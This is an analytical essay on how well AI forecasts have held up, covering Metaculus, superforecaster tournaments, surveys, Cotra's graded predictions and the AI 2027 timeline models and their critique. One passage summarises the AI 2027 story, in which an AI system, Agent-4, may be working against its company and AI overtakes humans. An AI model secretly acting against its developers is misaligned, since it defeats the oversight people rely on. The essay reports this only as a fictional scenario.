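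which is around July 2029, or a few months earlier if the curve flattens gradually. The actual median in July 2026 was August 2028. A crowd that had learned nothing except that it was still waiting should have moved its date even later, so by this reckoning the forecasters had come to expect weakly general AI *sooner*.

That conclusion needs some caution because, unlike one careful person, a crowd includes people who never return to update their forecasts. Their probability stays on dates that have passed, and if nobody had revised a forecast, the median would still have been April 2027. The median could have moved to August 2028 without anybody changing their mind about AI, if some people allowed for the passing months and others forgot about the question. The rule also assumes that a date is ruled out once it has passed, but here a panel might still choose a past date.

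The median on the general question moved for different reasons at different times. From February to October 2025 it went from April 2030 to June 2033. By the same calculation, passing time alone would have moved it to about the end of 2031, which is only around half of the delay. The rest must reflect changed beliefs or a change in who was forecasting. Over the next nine months, passing time alone should have pushed the median to about the end of 2034. Instead it came forward to October 2032, which suggests that the forecasters who were paying attention had become more impressed by AI.

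Doubts about the rules could also have pushed forecasts on the weak question later. A forecaster might be sure that a 2026 model could pass every test but still give a late date because she thinks nobody will stage a Loebner-style contest or certify what went into the training data. From October 2025 to July 2026, the weak question's median moved ten months later while the general question's moved eight months earlier, as we would expect if forecasters had begun to doubt the weak question's tests in particular. But time passing without either question resolving would produce a similar contrast, because forecasters had put much more probability on 2026 for the weak question.

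The medians don't support the claim that forecasters thought progress had stalled in 2026, and they can't show how much of the delay came from doubts about the rules. Metaculus could investigate by looking only at people who revised their forecasts in both periods and asking them why.

It is unclear how many Metaculus forecasters are predicting the event the question defines. Some critics suspect that people answer according to their own idea of AGI without reading the detailed resolution criteria. A forecaster who does that wouldn't consider whether the Loebner Prize still exists, and her date would be for a different event.

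### Do people have a reason to be careful?

Forecasters may have to wait years for any reward, and if transformative AI makes everybody rich, a prize for having predicted it will be worth less to the winner. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool*, Sempere points out that forecasters get no quick feedback on long-range questions, so they can't learn from their mistakes. Most of them are unpaid hobbyists, and he says that Metaculus's scoring encouraged them to forecast on many questions, which leaves little time for each.

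He also worries that forecasting "no change" scores too well. Suppose a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year. A forecaster who always says 0% has a perfect Brier score of 0 until it happens, while one who correctly says 2% scores 0.0004 every quiet year. If the catastrophe happens once in fifty years, their averages are 0.0200 and 0.0196. The 2% forecaster does slightly better over the whole period, but has the worse score until the catastrophe happens.

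The site shows some signs of carelessness. Users can suggest and vote on "key factors" that might affect the date. In October 2025, the factors listed under *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) included AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, which had 22 votes. By March 2026, the list for the general AI question included the AI bubble bursting as a reason for AI to arrive *earlier*. But voting on a joke takes a second and earns nothing, so this is weak evidence about how people make their forecasts.

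One reply to Sempere's objection is that people can build a record on shorter-term questions, such as those in the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament. Another, which Sempere discusses, is to ask people what a different group will be predicting in a year, so that they soon learn whether they were right. But that rewards them for predicting opinion, which may be wrong. He also cites a 2023 paper by Tetlock and colleagues in which experts without quick feedback achieved a Brier score of 0.07 when forecasting slow-moving political variables 25 years ahead. However, predicting "no change" works better for slow-moving variables than for others, and people forecasting AGI don't assume that things will stay as they are.

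Markets offer a different incentive, because traders can sell at a profit as soon as others come round to their view. Manifold's copy of the general question once had an expected date of 2036, several years later than any Metaculus median since 2025, although the rules were meant to be the same. Much of that gap could arise because Manifold's figure is an average, which a few very late dates pull up much more than a median. If 2028, 2031, 2036 and 2060 are equally likely, the median falls between 2031 and 2036 but the average is almost 2039. Only 23 people had traded in the market, so it is a weak check on a crowd of nearly two thousand.

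Manifold's largest market on the subject, *AGI When?*, attracted over a thousand traders. Traders bet on when an AI system will be able to pass a high-quality, adversarial Turing test, without the robotics or exams that Metaculus requires. In early 2025 a commenter noticed that the Manifold and Metaculus forecasts had converged on 2030, "with different definitions though". This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a system that can convince expert judges in conversation may still be years away from building the model Ferrari in Metaculus's question. Traders and forecasters who had both read their rules closely should probably have given different dates.

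## Short-range AI forecasts whose outcomes are known

Neither of Metaculus's questions about general AI has resolved, but people have made many AI forecasts covering a few months or years. Enough of those periods have ended to compare the forecasts with what happened.

### The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to run a forecasting tournament on AI progress, with cash prizes and 111 questions about outcomes six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, sorted the questions into four kinds: scores on AI benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems), computing power, numbers of new papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies.

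To test for bias, Prieto measured how much of the crowd's probability curve lay below the true answer to each question. If the crowd is unbiased and well calibrated, the true answer should fall in the lowest tenth of the curve about a tenth of the time, in the next tenth equally often, and so on. If AI keeps progressing faster than the crowd expects, the true answers bunch towards the top. Prieto found no sign of bunching across all the questions together, but the crowd had expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing power and papers, and those errors cancelled out. It was also slightly too optimistic about the economic indicators, though that could be chance.

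Prieto doubts that all of these questions were really about AI. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend on conference deadlines.

The crowd was not very accurate. He used a logarithmic score, on which higher is better and spreading probability evenly over the range of possible answers earns zero. The crowd averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and did worse than an even spread on about 30% of the questions. When it was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic, with the true answer more often in the bottom tenth of its probability distribution than between the 10th percentile and the median.

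Accuracy was no worse on questions that closed about two years before they resolved than on those that closed less than a year before, but this is weak evidence about long-range forecasting. Prieto's 95% interval for the effect of this time gap runs from −0.002 to 0.002 points per unit of time. If the unit is a day, as seems likely, the crowd could have lost up to 0.7 points for every extra year, which is as much as its average score. The 42 unresolved questions also presumably include most of the long-range ones.

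### What superforecasters expected from language models

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a forecasting contest in 2021. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated the best AI scores of June 2022 on two tests. On MMLU, which tests knowledge in 57 subjects, they predicted 57% and the best model scored 68%. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, they predicted about 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model scored 50%. Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper describe the contest on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

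Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. In mid-2022 he made new forecasts for the following July, and this time the true scores fell near the middle of his forecast distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Sarma and colleagues conclude that he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated and the Hypermind superforecasters were furthest off. Steinhardt's good result must mostly reflect his second set of forecasts.

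The largest test of superforecasters against experts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), began that summer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about threats to humanity, including AI. Participants worked through four stages, first alone and then in teams, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for reasoning that improved other people's (Hadshar, 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*). They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

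By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
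| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if these were four independent yes-or-no events, but they were far from independent because much the same advances in language models led to all four.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air. Both also did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or numbers that move slowly, which such rules predict well. The median of everyone's forecasts was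 much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

Both groups in the tournament forecast that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million, which already looks too low. In 2023, Cotra and Piper expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025. According to a reader who commented under their post, the tournament's full report shows that the experts began with much higher figures and made their forecast worse by lowering them after discussion with the other group.

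### What counts as a gold medal?

The 2.3% and 8.6% for the Mathematical Olympiad come from a question about what year AI would win a gold medal. The institute's summary omits the rules for deciding this and counts the "gold-level performance" of July 2025 as a success. Someone who read the question very literally might disagree, because the Olympiad awards medals to school students. Other people asked much the same question with different conditions.

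In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025 would win gold at it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. AI systems won gold in 2025, so Christiano was badly wrong about the medal. His Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is at most 0.71 (lower is better), and the likelihood ratio favours Yudkowsky by at least two to one. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and added a rule for choosing that problem in advance to prevent disputes. The winning systems in 2025 all failed on problem 6, usually the hardest, which is consistent with his 4%.

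Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) counts only open-source systems. It was still unresolved in October 2025, three months after the widely reported gold medals, with a median forecast of June 2026. A commenter under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* was interested in whether a system could win without training on past contest problems, and gave that only a 30 to 35% chance. According to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, some systems submitted proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check each step, and people had to rewrite the problems for those systems.

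The gold medals also depended on which problems came up. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that five of the 2025 problems were easy to medium for an Olympiad and that the sixth was "brutal"; only two other problems since 2000 had been as hard. AI systems could already solve problems like the first five, so they had mainly become more reliable. With two hard problems instead of one, the same systems might have missed gold, and the superforecasters' 2.3% forecast would have looked sensible until July 2026, when several systems got perfect scores.

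### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI progress during 2025, and 421 took part. Most followed the site, and half expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys did. Epoch AI compared the participants' median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
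|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (1 = expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
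| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were very close to the recorded outcomes, partly through luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% too low, and the median made afterwards was around 10% too high. Pooling the two groups gave a figure that was almost exactly right. The RE-Bench outcome comes from a model that researchers had tested on only five of the seven tasks, and other models from late 2025 might have scored higher.

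Forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high ones. A high score would suggest that a model was good at cyberattacks and so invite scrutiny. Forecasters therefore had to predict what companies would report as well as what the models could do.

The forecasters' largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold from the survey's figure. The same growth from the correct figure would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was almost fivefold.

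Some people also gave ranges that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across the seven questions, about 77% of the 906 ranges did. This is only limited evidence of good calibration, because everyone was forecasting the same seven numbers, which makes it closer to seven tests than to 906. For revenue, only 58% of ranges contained the answer.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to judge anyone on. (OpenAI removed a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could score that forecast.)

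### When would AI match the superforecasters?

Forecasters have also predicted when AI would become as good at forecasting as they are. The Forecasting Research Institute launched its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the source of the 2050 date for AGI, with 339 experts (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). In the panel's fifth survey, published in February 2026, the institute asked when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that compares AI systems' forecasts with people's.

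By July, AI systems seemed close to matching superforecasters, or perhaps had already done so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median. For a system by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear by chance about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. For two systems by xAI, the p-values were 0.16 and 0.15. The test didn't detect a difference, but that doesn't show that none exists. The institute says the results suggest parity more than victory.

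Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services and so has a stake in the answer, disputes even that. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared AI systems that kept improving with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024, and says the statistical method used to make that comparison becomes less reliable each month. Its earlier *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complained that the institute's summary of the February survey made superforecasters sound too "bullish" about AI.

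A forecaster on the panel who expected AI to win in 2026 can't yet claim to be right, even though both sides have the same scores. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should answer the complaint about old forecasts. If the result is another statistical tie, people will still have to decide whether that counts as AI beating the superforecasters.

### Cotra tries to grade a prediction

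Cotra took part in the AI Digest survey and came third. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the coming year on Planned Obsolescence. She listed five tasks that she was about 80% sure AI would be able to do by the end of 2026, and five harder ones to which she gave about 20%. In August she went back over all ten on Planned Obsolescence (2026), with help from two AI models called Fable and Sol. Her verdicts as of 13 August were:

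| Field | Task at 80% | Verdict | Task at 20% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Not yet, but on track | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
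| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure, or an excellent visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The last task, in full, was for AI to write, "from scratch", a paper that "could get published" in a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The forecast has a deadline, a probability and what seems to be a high, well-known standard. In the summer, AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, and formal proof checkers verified the results. Cotra concluded, and said online, that AI had done what she had predicted it probably wouldn't.

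Several people replied that AI agents couldn't explain their research well enough to write the paper on their own. Cotra had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, but she had written "write a paper". She now calls the result ambiguous and says the task feels "beaten in spirit". She adds that AI might not meet the literal wording by the end of the year because AI agents write so poorly.

The sentence has other gaps. "Could get published" doesn't require anyone to submit the paper, so somebody has to guess what a referee would say. It is also unclear whether "from scratch" allows a person to choose the problem. A stricter version could require a named journal to accept the paper by 31 December, but good mathematics journals can take more than a year to decide, so the forecast would partly be about how fast referees work. Cotra could instead have asked three editors to read the best AI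 manuscript of the year and vote on whether it could get published, and told them whether to judge the writing.

One unclear verdict noticeably changes her record. Suppose that by the end of the year AI can do four of the five easier tasks and none of the four harder ones besides the paper. Her average Brier score over the ten forecasts is then 0.10 if the paper doesn't count and 0.16 if it does, which is what a well-calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities.

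The birthday party task is hard to judge because nobody has published an example of AI doing it, though Cotra thinks AI may already have every skill required. Fable thought AI had probably done it somewhere, and Sol thought it probably hadn't. Cotra had expected some tasks to be hard to test and planned to rely on the judgment of friends who know the technology well.

Even the wording of the tasks changed slightly. In the January version on the Effective Altruism Forum, AI had to match "a top player" at *Slay the Spire 2*. In the version she graded in August, it had to match a top player who had been playing for 50 hours, which is easier. The change didn't affect the verdict, because in one project AI agents had won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 two levels higher.

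Her numerical forecasts were not always easier to check. She predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would rise from just under five hours to 24 by the end of the year. She warned at the time that METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, would need new tasks to measure such a long horizon accurately. By early March she thought the forecast was clearly too low.

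### Do the errors lean one way?

Until 2023, forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI would do on benchmarks. The Hypermind superforecasters, the Metaculus crowd and both groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament all did so. If this error were consistent, anyone could improve a forecast by adding a few points to the predicted score.

That would have been a poor rule for 2025. The AI Digest respondents' forecasts were well below the outcome on Cybench, somewhat below it on OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. Cotra's forecasts for that year were too high on nearly every benchmark, but for 2026 she estimates that AI reached her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. Forecasters seem to have corrected for their earlier surprises, sometimes by too much. The 2025 survey attracted people who expected rapid progress, so its better results don't show that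 forecasters in general had improved.

Outside benchmarks, forecasts have more often been too high. The Metaculus crowd overestimated the number of papers, and the AI Digest respondents overestimated public concern, as most Americans continued to worry about other things. But forecasters underestimated revenue and the cost of training runs, because companies sold subscriptions and bought computing power much faster than expected. These are large exceptions to the pattern of AI's abilities outrunning forecasts while its effects on the world lag behind them.

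The annual State of AI Report shows how often confident short-range predictions are too early. Each edition makes about ten predictions for the coming year and grades those from the previous edition. State of AI Report (2026) counts 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is 48% fully right, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. In the latest batch, only two of ten were full hits and five were partial, so the score depends more than before on how generously the authors grade themselves.

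They say that when they missed, they usually had the direction right but the timing wrong. In 2018 they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year, and this had happened by 2022. In 2023 they predicted that somebody would spend over $1 billion on training a single model, which counted as a miss after one year but later came true. If they had written "soon" instead of setting a deadline, both predictions would now count as successes. But not every miss was early. They also predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fade, and it didn't.

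The predictions carry no probabilities, so we can't tell from their 48% success rate whether the authors are overconfident. That rate would mean they were almost perfectly calibrated if they gave each prediction an even chance, but very overconfident if they were 90% sure of each. They also choose events that they consider unlikely by default, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, so it would be unfair to compare their record with a coin toss. For forecasts made up to 2024, they did best on companies' products and behaviour (75% with half credit) and worst on geopolitics and investment (38% each), though those last two categories had only four predictions each.

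### From benchmark scores to arrival dates

Somebody who forecasts benchmarks well hasn't necessarily shown that she can date AGI. Let *B* be the year in which AI passes some benchmark and *G* the number of years from then until AGI. The arrival date is

*T* = *B* + *G*

and a tournament on benchmarks tests only the first part. If a forecaster's uncertainty about *B* has a standard deviation of two years, her uncertainty about *G* has one of ten, and the two are independent, then her uncertainty about *T* has a standard deviation of √(2² + 10²), or about 10.2 years. Perfect knowledge of *B* would reduce that to ten.

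Forecasters disagree about *G*. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize. Lifland's median date for AGI was around 2031, while Erdil expects it to take several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so they could agree about next year's scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

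In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored −0.014 on average on the benchmark questions, and those who expected it later scored +0.059, where higher is better. The p-value was 0.39, so the difference could easily be chance. The 2025 benchmark results therefore gave readers little reason to prefer either group's dates.

One argument for a closer connection to AGI is that AI systems are solving longer and longer problems. OpenAI researcher Wei, asked how a gold medal in mathematics could help lead to AGI, told Scientific American that a year or two earlier his team had been testing models on school problems that an able person solves in a second or two. But an Olympiad problem is self-contained and has a clear standard for success. RE-Bench tasks share these features and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research, as Epoch AI points out,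 involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A model could therefore do very well on RE-Bench without being able to automate research.

Cotra is cautious for a related reason. She gave AI a 10% chance of almost fully automating AI research and development by the end of 2026. When AI did her easier tasks ahead of schedule, she didn't automatically raise her estimates for such milestones, because she had chosen those tasks partly for being easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI too.

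The 2022 tournament was designed to test whether accuracy on short-range questions could identify the people to trust about the long term. So far, the Forecasting Research Institute has found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the main risks by 2100. Those views were about catastrophe, not when AI would arrive, and only a few of the 38 questions were about AI. So few questions give a noisy measure of skill at forecasting AI, and noise weakens the measured correlation even if a real one exists.

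The participants' long-range answers don't inspire much confidence either. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. Such growth by 2070 would also count as growth by 2100, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. The superforecasters also gave a median date of 2060 for "advanced AI" that could pass a long Turing test and three other tests, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Those are different events, so the two answers may be consistent, but a planner would get very different impressions from them.

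The tournament will provide a more direct test in 2030, when one of its questions resolves on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom has affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom says yes, the superforecasters' Brier score will be 0.98 and the experts' 0.83, which would strongly favour the experts. If he doesn't, the scores will be 0.0001 and 0.0081, which would slightly favour the superforecasters but leave both groups' forecasts for later dates almost untested.

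## The AI 2027 scenario and its authors' revisions

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story about how AI might overtake people within three years. One co-author, Scott Alexander, helped write it up. *AI 2027* complains that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and it gives enough dates and numbers for readers to judge later who was right.

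### What happens in the scenario

AI 2027 follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. The scenario expresses this speedup as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

| Date in the story | What happens | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI agents can order food or update a spreadsheet, but unreliably | |
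| Early 2026 | AI takes over much of OpenBrain's routine coding | 1.5 |
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, and 10,000 people protest in Washington | About 2 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 is a "superhuman coder", much faster and cheaper than the best engineer | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |
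| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |
| December 2027 | AI is much better than the best human at every cognitive task | |

Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February 2027, so OpenBrain fears losing its lead if it slows down. In October a newspaper reveals that Agent-4 may be working against the company, and the story splits into two endings. The December date comes from the ending in which OpenBrain does not slow down.

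AI 2027 bases its account of 2025 and 2026 mostly on existing trends. Its authors were less sure about 2027, when AI begins to speed up research substantially in the scenario, and thought that year's events could plausibly unfold up to about five times faster or slower.

### One path and a range of dates

A scenario describes a single path, which its authors may think worth describing even if they don't expect events to follow it. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague stories are more likely to come true, but detailed ones give people specific hypotheses to examine. If a story makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%.

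The story's dates were also earlier than its authors' medians. According to Lifland, its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By the time they published, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. They still considered 2027 the most likely single year, or mode.

The mode and median of a forecast can easily differ by years. Suppose a forecaster gives 12% to all dates before 2027 combined, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and less to each later year. Her mode, the most likely year, is 2027, but her median is 2029, because that is when her running total passes 50%.

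In January 2026, after the authors had published a new model, several outlets reported that they had postponed their prediction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes The Guardian and others for implying that the authors had been confident about 2027, and The Washington Post for comparing their old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Comparing 2027 with December 2030 suggests a delay of almost four years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

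The authors were partly responsible. They concede that they did not report their old medians very prominently, and they added a note about them to the scenario's introduction only in November 2025. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", but its summary began with "we think" and described an intelligence explosion in 2027, which readers could fairly take as a forecast.

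### From a time horizon to a date

To estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive, Lifland and his colleague Nikola Jurkovic started from METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. In the simpler of their two methods, they took these steps:

1. Start from the best model's 80% time horizon in early 2025, about 15 minutes.
2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years.
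3. Choose how long the horizon takes to double, and whether the doublings speed up.
4. Add a few months for the system to become cheap and fast enough.
5. Shorten the total to allow for AI's help with AI research.

METR's estimates of the doubling time have varied. *AI 2027* quotes about seven months for 2019 to 2024 and about four months from 2024 onwards. With an updated set of tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. If a working year has 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings from 15 minutes and Lifland's is a little over sixteen. Starting in April 2025, with a constant doubling time and no allowance for the last two steps, they would reach their thresholds on these dates:

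| Doubling time | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Early 2031 | Late 2034 |
| 4 months | Mid-2028 | Late 2030 |
| 89 days | Late 2027 | Early 2029 |

The forecast dates span seven years, and data can resolve only part of the disagreement. METR can keep measuring how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete doubles, but nobody has observed a superhuman coder, so the task length that would indicate one is a guess.

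The newest models are reaching the limit of what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR's January 2026 table gave 50% time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", but warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Jurkovic's threshold is about 250 hours, at the stricter 80% success rate.

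### The curve that reaches infinity

Lifland and Jurkovic each gave about 40% of their probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the last, then *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *rⁿ*)/(1 − *r*)

months. With *T* = 4.5 and *r* = 0.9, ten doublings take about 29 months, compared with 45 if the doubling time stays constant. But as *n* grows, the total never exceeds 4.5/0.1 = 45 months. Within four years, the time horizon becomes infinite.

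A computational physicist who writes as titotal focused on this curve in the main published criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025). The date on which the curve becomes infinite doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Even if the best model of 2025 could only do tasks that take a person a nanosecond, the curve would still pass any threshold before 2029. The forecasters also fixed the 10% figure without allowing for uncertainty, although it was one of the most influential numbers in the model.

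They expected some acceleration because going from week-long tasks to year-long ones may require fewer new skills than going from hour-long tasks to week-long ones. titotal doubted this even for people, and thought it even less likely for language models, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. Two accelerating curves fitted METR's data about equally well, but one reached an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of only a few months.

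The model's allowance for AI's help with research conflicted with Jurkovic's own estimate. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

The authors preferred their second method, "benchmarks and gaps", which starts by estimating when AI will match the best people on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. In their write-up they fitted a curve to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen by judgment. Alexander and Kokotajlo had also shared a graph as the scenario's prediction, but it hadn't come from the model.

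Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They agreed with titotal about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for acceleration and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They defended their use of judgment, arguing that several important factors can't yet be measured and that leaving them out would make the forecast worse. They still called superhuman coders by 2027 "a serious possibility", a phrase Kent's colleagues had taken to mean anything from 20% to 80%, but they also gave numbers. Lifland's updated model had medians of 2029 and 2030, depending on the method, and a probability of roughly 25% to 40% that a superhuman coder would arrive by the end of 2027. If none exists by then, those probabilities will have Brier scores of 0.06 to 0.16.

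titotal's critique shows that the simulations added less evidence than their graphs suggested, so readers who trusted the result were mostly trusting the forecasters' judgment. The critique doesn't show that 2027 was the wrong date, and titotal declined to offer another.

### How fast is reality moving compared with the story?

In February 2026 the authors compared their predictions for 2025 with what happened. They expressed each result as a pace, where 1 means reality was on schedule and 0.5 means it was moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading companies reached $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months later. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so its pace was between a third and a half of the one predicted.

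The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall pace at about 65%. The results varied a lot:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- Growth in computing power was mostly on schedule.
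- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model in which superhuman coders arrive in March 2027, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the mistaken graph.

The first time-horizon figure modestly supports the model, although many of the curves titotal considered were still close together after one year.

The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power, so the authors averaged within each category first, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors preferred the lower figures because computing power is only an indirect sign of what AI can do. That is a sensible reason, but the choice of method affects the overall figure as much as most of the predictions do.

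The score for how much AI speeds up AI research was especially low, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the starting point. After the scenario came out, METR published a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down, so the authors decided that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said they had mostly changed their minds about the level of this speed-up, and much less about how quickly it was growing.

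The authors later raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August 2026 they gave 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from changes in what they counted. For the August grading, the AI Futures Project removed old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where actual progress had fallen furthest behind the predictions.

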